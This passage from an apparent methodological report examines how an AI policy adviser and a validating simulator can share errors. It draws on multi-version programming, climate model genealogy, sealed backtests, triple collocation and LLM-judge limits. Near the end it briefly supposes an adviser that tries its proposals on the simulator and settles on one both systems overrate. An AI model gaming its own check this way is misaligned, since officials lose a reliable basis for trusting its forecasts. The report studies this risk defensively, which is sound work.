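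RoBERTa's training text probably doesn't explain its different errors, since it also came largely from the web. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera fine-tuned RoBERTa on human labels for each task, while the generative models received only instructions and sometimes a few examples. RoBERTa could therefore learn how the human coders distinguished civil from uncivil text. A ministry might get a similar benefit by fine-tuning its simulator on local enrolment records that the adviser hasn't seen, even if the two models' original training text overlapped.

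### What could cause the shared errors

If shared training text is the main cause of shared errors, a simulator trained on truly separate text should make few of the adviser's errors, except on policies whose effects are hard for anyone to predict. Which errors they still share should also depend on what their texts contain. For example, if only the adviser's text includes a famous but exaggerated report on school subsidies, only the adviser should overestimate the subsidies' effect.

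Models may also make similar errors because they describe the same world, and training them on separate corpora wouldn't make an unprecedented policy any easier to predict. However, this can't easily explain why two models would both overestimate the effects of subsidies by 5 points on average, because accurate text about those effects should bring both models' estimates closer to the true values.

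Shared human bias is a more serious problem for this approach. People writing in different languages or centuries may all exaggerate how much a payment changes behaviour. Models would then learn the same mistake from training collections that share no text, and their errors should resemble those of people who have never used AI. Spiro's third study offers weak evidence for this explanation. If it is right, the ministry would do better with records of what families did than with more writing about them.

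Similar feedback training may also cause models to make similar errors. If it does, their errors should be more alike after this training than before it, and training the simulator on separate text would help little unless its feedback were also separate. Spiro lists this possibility but didn't test it.

Similar architecture may also contribute to shared errors, since nearly all of these models are transformers. *Chronologic* scores models on how human their writing seems, and gives talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, a 32.6, not far above Gemini 3.7 Flash's 27.4. Models trained on very different text can evidently still share some features of style, though this doesn't show that they make the same errors.

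Several of these causes probably operate at once. Changing the training text changed what models were good at and how they represented concepts, so training on separate text will probably remove some shared errors. It probably won't remove them all, because some policies are hard to predict from any text and some biases are common to most writers. The evidence doesn't show how large the reduction would be.

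### The experiment that would decide

No one appears to have trained capable language models on non-overlapping text and published a comparison of their errors on social or policy outcomes. The closest work is Levine and colleagues' comparison of talkie with its "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web text. They report each model's accuracy, but not how often both were wrong on the same questions.

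Anyone could take that further step, because talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers both models for download. Researchers would describe past policies to each model and compare the probabilities it gives to different endings, such as "more children went to school" and "no more children went to school". This method works on versions without chat training, so it avoids the influence of the Claude models that graded and conversed with talkie.

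One pair of models isn't enough to show whether separate training gives separate errors, because any two models' errors can differ by chance. Luo and colleagues list other models trained from scratch on old text, including their own TypewriterLM and GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on text up to 1900. These models probably share many old books with talkie, so researchers could compare errors within the old-text group, within a group of models trained on modern text, and between the two groups.

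| Pair of models | If shared text is the main cause | If something else is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on the web | Similar errors | Similar errors |
| Both trained on old text | Similar errors | Similar errors |
| One of each | Different errors | Similar errors |

A fair comparison would need models that are about equally accurate. A weak model that guesses at random has a phi of 0 with any adviser, whatever its training data, so talkie might look independent only because it is less accurate. To rule this out, researchers could compare talkie with a web-trained model that had less training and makes about as many mistakes. Levine and colleagues have already trained pairs of old and modern models with several amounts of computing power.

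The measured effects of the test policies must be new to every model, which is easy to ensure for talkie but rules out most published trials for a current adviser. Someone would also have to rewrite each description so that a model from 1930 could follow it, for example by turning a mobile-phone payment into a postal order. Distinguishing an error correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.4 would take roughly 200 separate trials. Vivalt's 862 forecasts wouldn't be enough, because they come from only 21 papers, and when one result in a paper is surprising, the others tend to be too.

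Two additions would help separate the remaining explanations. Giving all the models the same chat training and repeating the test would show whether feedback makes their errors more alike. Comparing their errors with forecasts that people made before 2022 would show whether the models have inherited a common human bias.

Even a clear result from a model trained on old text would leave some doubt about modern simulators. Talkie might avoid the adviser's mistakes about school subsidies only because its training text doesn't cover those subsidies. If so, giving it modern knowledge could introduce the same mistakes. A more decisive experiment would divide recent text between two models by publisher, so that both learned about modern families but from different writers. This would cost much more, and the developer would have to keep half of its text out of each model.

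## Whether hand-written models escape the adviser's errors

An adviser's mistakes can get into an agent-based or mechanistic economic model while people are building it, even though it runs no language model that could share the adviser's training text. A programmer may ask an AI to write the code or to suggest how households behave. The equations may come from papers that the adviser was also trained on, and the builders may tune the parameters to statistics in its training data.

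### Twenty-seven programs for one task

People can make the same mistake even when they solve the same problem separately. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Working from the same specification, each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the task, but they could consult any reference books. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted program.

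Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved students from both. The programs had to determine, among other things, whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. Knight and Leveson blame a poor grasp of geometry rather than unclear instructions.

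Economists could make similar omissions. If the ministry's subsidy stops when a child misses more than a week of classes, two economists working separately might both forget that some families will lose the payment. An adviser trained on economists' writing could make the same omission.

Some engineers at the time argued that two programs could test each other, since they were unlikely to contain the same faults. If the outputs agreed, nobody would need to work out the right answer. The ministry reasons the same way when it funds a subsidy because two forecasts match. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had relied on this assumption and so might have missed any errors the programs shared. They caution that their own result comes from one small problem, and they don't conclude that using several versions is useless.

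### AI programmers

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have since repeated the missile task. Ron and colleagues used five agent systems running 23 models, and found nearly four times as many joint failures as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems and 34 of 52 pairs from the same system, so changing the system helped only a little.

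*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with more varied tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 65.9 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict from their separate failure counts. On extreme inputs, such as the largest values allowed, the figure was 71.8 per cent.

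They also let groups of programs vote on each answer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made the groups much more reliable than single programs. The table shows what fraction of that improvement groups of three achieved.

| Feature | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

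Mixing models helped most, but even mixed groups lost more than half of the possible improvement, and groups of five did no better. A ministry that uses AI to program its simulator should therefore choose a model from outside the adviser's family, but it should not expect this to make the errors independent. The study left out the largest models, and the stronger models it included shared fewer failures with the others, so current models may do better. However, Kim and colleagues found the opposite trend on multiple-choice questions.

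Nogueira's team also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. An adviser and a simulator could likewise err on different past policies because they share a misconception. Their errors would look fairly independent in a backtest, but both could still be wrong about the next policy for the same reason.

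Some builders of policy models already use AI programmers. PolicyEngine, which develops tax-and-benefit microsimulations, has published a set of Claude agents for this work. One agent writes the benefit rules as code and another writes the tests, each in isolation. This prevents the second agent from copying the first one's mistakes, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked in isolation and still made some of the same mistakes. If both agents misread in the same way which children a benefit covers, the faulty code will pass the tests. A Claude adviser could make the same mistake in its forecast, and checking the forecast against the model would not reveal it.

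### Behaviour suggested by a language model

AI can also influence which rules the modeller chooses. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling*, a 2025 review, describes using language models at several stages of modelling, including to identify feedback loops and check whether a model's assumptions are consistent.

*LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (Faiud, Khaleghy and colleagues, 2026) shows how such suggestions become part of a simulator. The researchers started from a calibrated model of Irish dairy farms, in which a farm's probability of installing solar panels depends on how profitable the panels would be. They then asked ChatGPT-5.5 for three ways to adjust this probability, called conservative, balanced and optimistic. For each, ChatGPT weighted five influences, such as grants and electricity prices, and said how strongly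 farms respond to them overall. The researchers inspected and refined the numbers before making them final.

In the resulting model, each farm has a score B between 0 and 100, where 50 is neutral. The model multiplies the farm's original probability by

m = 1 + s(B − 50)/50,

where s is the strength of the response, subject to upper and lower limits on m. The conservative version sets s at 0.25 and the optimistic version at 0.70. A farm with a score of 60 and a 10 per cent chance of installing panels would therefore have a chance of 10.5 per cent in the first version and 11.4 per cent in the second.

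The numbers ChatGPT helped to choose affect the forecasts, even though ChatGPT plays no part once the simulation starts and an inspector would see only ordinary arithmetic. All three versions, even the conservative one, predicted more installations than the original model under every support package. They also changed the apparent effect of policy. Moving from the least to the most generous package added 384 farms in the original model and 482 in the optimistic version, about a quarter more. If an OpenAI adviser overestimated how farmers respond to support, a simulator built this way could confirm the overestimate.

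Faiud and colleagues ran 500 simulated futures with each of five random seeds and found the results stable, but a consistent exaggeration would be just as stable. They acknowledge that the numbers don't measure how farmers decide, and that they didn't compare the numbers with experts' choices or with answers to other prompts. They present the work as a method for keeping AI suggestions explicit and bounded, and don't claim that it forecasts better.

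The adviser's assumptions would enter when the language model drafts the weights and the strength of the response. Human review may not remove them, because people who edit a draft tend to stay close to it. The ministry could ask its economists to write down their own numbers before they see the AI's.

### Theory and statistics in common

Even if no AI helped to build the simulator, the adviser may have been trained on its predictions. Suppose the ministry uses a published model of household choice, and the paper reports that a subsidy of €40 a month would raise enrolment by 8 points. An adviser trained on the paper may repeat that figure. Its agreement with the simulator would then show only that both predictions came from the same paper. This is a particular risk with well-studied programmes such as PROGRESA, for which both the predictions and the measured effects are public.

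The ministry can test whether the adviser is recalling the paper's results by running the model on several cases that the paper doesn't cover, such as €55 a month for families who live more than five kilometres from a school. It should keep the results private until the adviser has answered. If the adviser and the model agree on the published case but not on the new ones, the adviser was probably recalling the paper. If they agree on the new ones too, the adviser may have learned the theory behind the model, and both could then be wrong if the theory is wrong.

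The adviser can also influence the simulator if an economist asks it which assumptions are standard and builds them into the model, which makes the two more alike. The simulator and the adviser can also take the same assumption separately from the literature. For example, many economists would expect a euro of grant to affect schooling about as much as a euro of the wages a child gives up to attend. In Mexico, Attanasio and colleagues found that the grant had a much larger effect. A simulator and an adviser that relied on the usual assumption would both forecast too small a rise in enrolment.

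A faulty statistic can have the same effect. Suppose the school register keeps counting children who have dropped out. The economists calibrate their model to the register and the adviser learns from reports that quote it, so both the model and the adviser overstate enrolment. If officials also backtest them against the register, both will look accurate. A headcount in a random sample of schools would reveal the problem.

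Random noise in the reference, by contrast, can make independent systems look related. If the adviser, the simulator and the reference all have independent random errors of the same size, half the variance in the calculated errors of the adviser and the simulator comes from the reference, so those errors correlate at 0.5. Abramowitz and colleagues report the same figure for independent climate models, because chance variation in the real climate enters every model's error. When a ministry's reference is noisy, a correlation of 0.5 is therefore not proof of shared lineage.

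### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have studied in detail how hand-written models come to share assumptions. In *Climate model genealogy* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that most models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. When they grouped models by simulated temperatures and rainfall, the groups largely matched the components the models shared.

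*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traces the ancestry of 167 models. Modelling groups often copy an existing model's code and develop it under a new name, so outsiders may assume the two models are unrelated. The paper cites an estimate that 24 models in one international comparison were equivalent to only about 8 independent ones. Its later version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (2023), identifies 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties.

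These families affect the conclusions scientists draw from averages. The two most recent generations of models differed in how much warming they predicted from carbon dioxide. This difference shrank when Kuma's team gave less weight to models with many close relatives. For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, after removing near-copies held by different institutions. They also cite evidence that choosing models for accuracy while ignoring shared ancestry can give a worse average than choosing at random.

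The Bank of Canada's model, the Oxford model and Meligrana's software are all economic agent-based models descended from the model of Austria. If a ministry ran all three, their predictions could agree because the models had inherited the same rule. Di Domenico and colleagues rebuilt the Austrian model independently, which is a good way to catch programming errors, but a faithful rebuild keeps the original's assumptions.

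Kuma and colleagues note that related models may also agree because they have all come closer to the truth. Officials should worry most about shared rules that have little evidence behind them, such as a rule for how much of a new subsidy families will spend.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Hand-written models still have an important advantage, because an official can find a doubtful assumption, change it and run the model again. Suppose the simulator predicts a rise of 8 points on the assumption that every eligible family claims the subsidy. If only 60 per cent claim and they respond as before, the prediction falls to 4.8 points. This shows the official that the simulator's agreement with the adviser depends on the claim rate, and the official can look up how many families claimed the last subsidy. In the solar-panel model, setting s to zero removes the AI-drafted adjustment and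 restores the original forecast.

A language model has no such setting. Officials can write in the prompt that only 60 per cent of families will claim, but they can't be sure that nothing else in the forecast will change. Researchers can alter some of a model's internal representations, as Zhou and colleagues did with its representations of countries, but that is far from isolating an assumption about how parents respond to money.

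Inspection has limits, though. Officials can't change a rule nobody thought to write, such as one for families too ashamed to claim. Errors can also offset each other. Abramowitz and colleagues warn that a climate model can look accurate because a poor representation of one process compensates for a flaw elsewhere. Correcting only one of two such errors would make the model do worse in a backtest, so a modeller might wrongly restore the error. Suspect assumptions are therefore worth changing in pairs as well as one at a time.

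Someone also has to understand the simulator's code. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* warns that relying too much on AI may weaken modellers' understanding of their own models, and that small programming mistakes may go unnoticed. If a simulator has thousands of lines of code and no official has read them, it is open to inspection only in principle.

To keep the advantage, builders should record where each rule came from and who or what wrote it. Ron and colleagues recorded the agent system, model and programming language behind every program, so they could see that failures were shared across different systems, models and languages. For the school subsidy, part of the record might look like this.

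| Assumption | Evidence | Written by | How the adviser could share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income spent | New budget survey | Ministry economist | Unlikely if the survey is unpublished |
| Response to the subsidy | Published foreign trial | Ministry economist | It may have read the same trial |
| Effect of distance to school | None | Adviser's model family, edited by staff | It may hold the same belief |
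| Eligibility rules | The law | Another company's coding agent | Both may misread the law |

Officials could then replace every number that came from the adviser's model family, run the simulator again, and report both results. In this example they would start with the number for the effect of distance, because no evidence supports it.

Tests of the code should come from outside the AI system that wrote it. The benefits office could supply real cases in which its staff have worked out a family's payments by hand, including unusual ones such as a child who moves between two homes. These cases would catch a misreading of the law that a second AI might repeat.

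The builders should also keep the equations and code, not only a description in words. *ODD+LLM* (2026) notes that the standard template for describing agent-based models moved from verbal rules to equations in 2020 because verbal descriptions weren't enough to rebuild a model. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) provides some evidence of how much code matters. Two coding agents tried to reproduce a table from a published study. From the methods section alone, they matched the direction and statistical significance of 69 and 78 per cent of the results. With the original code, they reproduced every number exactly.

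The record should include the data used for tuning and the builders' measures of success, which Abramowitz and colleagues also ask of climate modellers. Keeping such a record during the work is much easier than reconstructing it later. Few climate models have public code, so Kuma and colleagues had to piece together the models' ancestry from published papers, project records and the modelling centres' websites.

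## Estimating error correlation when few outcomes are known

A record of who wrote each rule can show officials how the adviser and the simulator might share errors, but they need measured outcomes to find out whether the two do. The earlier examples assumed the ministry had 100 past policies with known effects. The ministry may struggle to find 30 for a current adviser, because the adviser's training data already covers most evaluated policies.

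### A sealed backtest

Suppose the ministry tests its adviser on PROGRESA, the Mexican school subsidy. If the adviser has memorized the trial's result, it will repeat that result, and its measured error will be 0. If it has memorized the result of every trial in the test, its errors can't correlate with anything, so even a simulator that normally repeats the adviser's mistakes will look independent.

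A simulator trained only on old text, such as talkie, solves half of this problem, because it is forecasting the results but the adviser is still recalling them. The ministry could test an older version of the adviser, for which more results are new, but this would measure the older version's errors, which can differ from the current version's. On the same 21 papers, GPT-5.1's average squared error was 40 per cent higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

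A better option is a *sealed backtest*. Officials choose policies whose results appear after the adviser's training ends, and record the adviser's and the simulator's predictions before looking at the results. Vivalt ran this kind of test on advisers alone, using trials that researchers had registered in advance. Developers sometimes give two cutoff dates, and a cautious ministry would use the later one. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists May 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and August 2025 as the end of the training data.

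Results can also become public before the paper does. Vivalt found early results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, a programme report and press coverage, and excluded all affected papers. The models' self-reports indicated recall of results from some of the excluded papers but none of the remaining ones. Five of the 39 plans also described pilot results. One, for a study of nursing-home admissions, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. An adviser and a simulator that both relied on the same pilot would make similar errors, so the ministry should delete pilot results from the plan before giving it to either system.

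Officials then write questions that specify the policy, the group, the outcome, the date and the unit. Vivalt had Claude Opus 5 draft the questions and GPT-6 Astra review them, but a ministry would do better to keep its adviser's model family out of this step. The adviser and the simulator both answer without web access, and an outside body such as the statistics office stores the answers. The ministry should also register the models, prompts and measures of accuracy in advance, as *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* did before comparing language models with two vaccination trials. Whoever matches the published results to the questions shouldn't see the forecasts.

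Few questions remain after this process. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions from 39 papers, matched 5,307 to a reported result, and kept 1,459 from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends in April 2026, and roughly six months of newer results supplied only 21 papers. At that rate, collecting 200 papers would take nearly five years, and few of them would be about schools.

### What a small test can establish

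To find out how precise a measured correlation r is, statisticians usually convert it to a scale on which its sampling error is close to a bell curve:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3),

where n is the number of policies. A correlation of 0.5 gives a z of 0.549. With 30 policies the standard error is 0.192, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from 0.172 to 0.926. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.17 and 0.73. The table shows the intervals for a measured correlation of 0.5 and what they imply for the effective number of predictors.

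| Policies | 95 per cent interval | Effective number of predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | 1.16 to 1.71 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 1.22 to 1.50 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 1.25 to 1.44 |

With 30 policies, the ministry can't tell whether the simulator provides most of the benefit of a second, independent predictor or almost none. It would also struggle to choose between simulators, because another with a measured error correlation of 0.3 would have an interval from −0.07 to 0.60, which overlaps heavily with the first simulator's interval.

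The precision of an estimated correlation depends on the number of separate trials. If Vivalt's 862 forecasts for GPT-6 Astra were all independent, a correlation of 0.5 would have an interval from 0.45 to 0.55. If each of the 21 papers counted only once, the interval would run from 0.09 to 0.77. The real precision lies between the two. A ministry can estimate it by drawing whole papers at random, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculating the correlation each time. Vivalt resamples papers this way to compare the accuracy of different settings. The method also suits right-or-wrong records, for which the formula above is only a rough guide.

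### Correcting for a noisy reference

The ministry can remove the spurious correlation that a noisy reference creates if it knows how noisy the trials are. Let a and s be the true errors of the adviser and the simulator, and let u be the error in the reference, with variance v. Subtracting the reference from each prediction gives measured errors of a − u and s − u, and their covariance is

Cov(a − u, s − u) = Cov(a, s) − Cov(a, u) − Cov(s, u) + v.

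If the reference's error is unrelated to either system's, the two middle terms are zero, and the measured covariance equals the true covariance plus v. Each system's measured error variance also rises by v.

Suppose both systems have a true error variance of 4 and their covariance is 1, so the true correlation is 0.25. If v is also 4, the measured covariance is 5 and both measured variances are 8, which gives a correlation of 0.63. Subtracting v from all three figures recovers the right answer:

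(5 − 4)/√((8 − 4)(8 − 4)) = 0.25.

The average squared standard error of the trials estimates v. Vivalt uses it to adjust the accuracy of the forecasts. Among the 538 GPT-6 Astra forecasts with a known standard error, this adjustment reduced the average squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so noise in the studies accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the apparent error. If two systems were this accurate, with no average bias and fully independent errors, their apparent errors would still have a correlation of about 0.39.

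The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 30 policies, the interval for the measured correlation of 0.63 runs from 0.34 to 0.80. The interval for the corrected value of 0.25 would run from −0.32 to 0.61, even if the variances were known exactly. The corrected correlation is also sensitive to v. It would be 0.33 if the ministry put v at 3.5 instead of 4, and 0.14 if it put v at 4.5. A few large trials may therefore be more useful than many small ones.

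Standard errors measure only sampling error, so this correction doesn't account for mistakes in the data, such as a school register that still counts children who have dropped out. It also overcorrects if the builders calibrated the simulator to the same faulty register. The simulator's errors will then correlate with the reference's errors, making Cov(s, u) positive, and subtracting v will make the two systems look more independent than they are.

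### Three systems and no outcomes

Earth scientists often have to judge instruments without knowing the true value of what they measure. One of their methods, *triple collocation*, which dates from 1998, estimates the errors of three systems from the differences between them. The ministry could apply it to forecasts from its adviser (x₁), its simulator (x₂) and a human panel (x₃), even for policies that nobody has tried. If each forecast is the true effect plus an error e, the true effect disappears when one forecast is subtracted from another, so

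Cov(x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₃) = Var(e₁) − Cov(e₁, e₂) − Cov(e₁, e₃) + Cov(e₂, e₃).

If the three systems err independently, the covariances are zero and the result is the adviser's error variance. Swapping the labels gives the error variances of the other two systems.

The method goes wrong when the adviser's and simulator's errors are correlated, which is the situation the ministry is worried about. Suppose the true error variances are 4 for the adviser, 4 for the simulator and 9 for the panel, and the adviser's and simulator's errors have a covariance of 3, a correlation of 0.75.

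| System | True error variance | Triple collocation's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Simulator | 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Panel | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

The calculation subtracts the shared error from the two systems that have it and adds it to the panel, which doesn't. Officials would think the panel's error variance was 12 times the adviser's, when it is little more than twice as large. They might then drop the only system that could catch the shared mistakes.

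Weather researchers have run into this problem with real data. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) compares two ways of measuring wind from satellite images with readings from weather balloons. Both satellite methods track the same clouds and moisture, so they share an error that the balloons lack. The balloons' estimated error was 3.7 to 4.9 metres per second, far more than their instruments would produce. Three systems can't determine four unknowns (three variances and the shared error), so the paper treats the balloon figure as an upper limit and the satellite error estimates as lower limits. It can still rank the satellite methods, because the shared error lowers both of their estimates equally. The paper leaves out a fourth dataset because it had absorbed both balloon readings and satellite winds. For the same reason, a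 ministry would have to leave out a simulator calibrated to the panel's answers.

In *Evaluation Of Assumptions In Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis*, Yilmaz and Crow (2014) checked the method at four watersheds with extensive ground instruments. The three systems were two kinds of satellite sensor and a land-surface model. Correlated errors made up a significant part of the total variance and generally caused the method to understate the true random error.

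Danielson, Johannessen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* that triple collocation works only if the shared error is small or already known, so it cannot be used to measure that error. They also describe a partial workaround. Sofia Caires and Andreas Sterl studied satellite measurements of wind and waves, and found that two satellites' errors looked smaller when both were in the same trio of data sources than when each was grouped with buoys and a weather model. Allowing for the difference at least doubled the satellites' estimated error variance, although Caires and Sterl thought the shared error might be smaller than this adjustment implied.

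The ministry could do the same by adding a mechanistic economic model (x₄). In a trio with the panel and the mechanistic model, the adviser's estimated error variance would be 4 instead of 1, and the difference of 3 is its covariance with the simulator. A single formula gives the same answer:

Cov(x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄) = 3.

This is probably the most useful estimate available without outcomes, but it assumes that the panel and the mechanistic model err independently of the two AI systems and of each other. If the errors of the panel and the mechanistic model had a covariance of 2, the formula would give 5.

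None of these calculations can detect an average error that every system shares, because adding 5 points to all the forecasts leaves the differences between them unchanged. When only some systems share the error, the result depends on how many do. Corrada-Emmanuel, Zahrebelski and Pantridge (2019), in *Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors*, analyse a method that selects the smallest total bias that would explain the differences. If the adviser and simulator both overstate effects by 5 points and the panel is right, the method wrongly gives the panel a bias of minus 5 points. If only two of five systems are biased, it gives the right answer. In a ministry with four language models and one panel, most of the systems could easily share a bias, and the method would then give the wrong answer.

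### Patterns of agreement

Yes-or-no forecasts allow a different approach, which Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel has developed in a series of papers. Suppose three systems say whether each policy raised enrolment. There are eight possible patterns of answers, such as yes, no, yes. If the systems err independently, the share of policies with that pattern is

f = P a₁(1 − a₂)a₃ + (1 − P)(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₃),

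where P is the share of policies that worked, a is a system's accuracy on those policies and b is its accuracy on the rest. The eight patterns give seven independent equations for seven unknowns. As Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) shows in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, there are only two solutions, one of which is the truth and the other its mirror image, with "worked" and "didn't work" swapped.

The paper tests this on 20,000 US census records, which small neural networks had sorted by whether the person had a job. One of the two groups actually had 2,000 members. The equations estimated 1,776, while taking the majority answer as correct gave 3,583. The networks had identical designs, but each was trained on different people and different facts about them, which made their errors nearly independent. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to make errors more independent by using separate data,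 but Corrada-Emmanuel tried about 100 ways of dividing up the facts to find a suitable one, and a ministry can't do that with the text used to train a commercial adviser.

The equations can also test whether the errors are independent. The solution for P contains a square root, but the true share must be a ratio of whole numbers, such as 18 out of 30, so an irrational result proves that the errors were not exactly independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that this has limited practical use, since the errors of real systems are nearly always somewhat correlated and the test doesn't measure how much.

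The paper proposes a more practical check that uses four systems, which form four trios. Each system belongs to three trios, so the equations give three estimates of its accuracy, and large differences between these suggest correlated errors. On one artificial dataset with almost no correlation, the estimates agreed to within about 1 per cent. On a set of emails, the estimates were consistent and accurate for ordinary messages, where errors were nearly independent, but inconsistent for spam, where errors were more correlated. The paper presents only the runs that came closest to independence.

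For numerical forecasts, the same paper proves that systems can pass this check if every pair has the same error covariance. Suppose four language models each have an error variance of 4 and every pair has a covariance of 3. The estimates from every trio will put each model's variance at 1, so they will agree but all be wrong. Exactly equal covariances are unlikely, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note, but models trained on much the same web text could come close, and a ministry with 30 policies couldn't tell the difference.

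In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) later used failures of the equations to reject trios that were too correlated. The remaining trios sometimes gave estimates accurate to about 1 per cent, but even small correlations were still hard to handle and could cause large mistakes near certain combinations of accuracies.

Another of these methods doesn't assume independence. If the adviser and simulator disagree on 15 of 30 yes-or-no questions, exactly one is wrong each time, so at least one has made 8 or more mistakes. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to questions with three answers. The method checks every possible mix of correct answers and raises an alarm if no mix would let both systems meet a chosen standard. In an example with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, it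 showed that GPT-4 and a group of human graders couldn't both be more than 50 per cent accurate on every type of answer. The alarm is never false, however correlated the errors are, but it can't identify which system is at fault.

It also can't detect shared mistakes when the systems agree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this difference between agreement and disagreement. If the adviser and simulator give the same answer on all 30 policies, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Circular validation produces this kind of agreement, so the ministry still needs some real outcomes.

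### Stretching a few outcomes with a model judge

The ministry might try to make its 30 outcomes go further by asking a language model to judge the adviser's forecasts for hundreds of other policies. It would average the judge's marks, then correct the average by the gap between the judge's marks and the truth on the 30 policies where it knows both. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much any such unbiased method can gain. However many forecasts the judge marks, it can multiply the effective number of true outcomes by at most

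1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. With a ρ of 0.5, the ministry's 30 outcomes are worth at most 40.

Dorner and colleagues also show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the adviser's forecasts. In that case 30 outcomes are worth at most 60. The same mathematics applies to the joint error rate, from which the ministry calculates phi. If the adviser and simulator are both wrong on 21 per cent of policies, a judge that identifies these cases with 50 to 79 per cent accuracy can at best double the effective number of outcomes.

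In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped a little. The gain can be larger when judging is easier than forecasting. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the adviser could multiply the effective number of known outcomes by up to four. But it is hard to see why a language model would be much better at judging an unmeasured policy effect than at forecasting it.

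A judge can often agree with the truth and still be useless. If the adviser is usually right, a judge that approves most of its forecasts at random will usually be right too, but its verdicts give no information about which forecasts are wrong.

A weak judge can rank a worse simulator above a better one. Suppose the judge is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, simulator A is right on those 70 and 10 more, and simulator B is right on those 70 and 20 more. A repeats 20 of the judge's mistakes and B repeats 10, so A scores 90 against the judge's answers and B scores 80, although B is more accurate. A ministry that used a model from its adviser's family as the judge could end up choosing the simulator that shares the most errors with the adviser.

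### From tried policies to new ones

Even a precise estimate of the correlation describes only the policies in the test, all of which somebody thought worth trying. Vivalt's sample also included only studies with a detailed public plan, and such studies may be the easiest to forecast. New policies are probably harder to forecast, which could raise the correlation. It could also fall, because an untried policy has no exaggerated reports of its results to mislead both the adviser and the simulator.

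The ministry can get some idea of how much the error correlation varies between types of policy by holding out a whole type, as Keane and Wolpin did with welfare benefits in Texas. It could measure the correlation on cash payments and then on school meals. If the results were 0.2 and 0.7, it would have little reason to expect the average of 0.45 for a new bus service. With only a dozen policies of each type, however, the difference might be chance.

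An adviser that picks the design with the best forecast out of 20 will tend to pick one whose effect it overestimates. Suppose it overestimates the chosen design by 4 points, and the adviser's and simulator's errors have equal variance and no average bias. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the simulator will overestimate the design by about 1 point, and officials will see a gap of about 3 points between the forecasts. If the correlation is 0.75, the simulator will overestimate it by about 3 points, and the gap will be only about 1 point.

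If the adviser can try its proposals on the simulator first, it may settle on one that both systems overrate, in which case the backtest will have understated the risk. Officials should run the simulator only after the adviser has committed to a proposal. They could also pilot a few of its recommendations, chosen at random, to get outcomes for the kind of policy it actually selects.

A report of the remaining error correlation should give enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust the estimate. For the ministry's subsidy check, the report might contain the following.

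| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions and cutoff dates | Adviser trained to April 2026; simulator unchanged since May |
| Policies tested | 30 separate trials, after excluding 4 with early disclosures |
| Types of policy | Cash payments and fee waivers; no school building |
| Average errors | Adviser +2.0 points; simulator +1.5 points |
| Measured correlation | 0.63 (0.34 to 0.80) |
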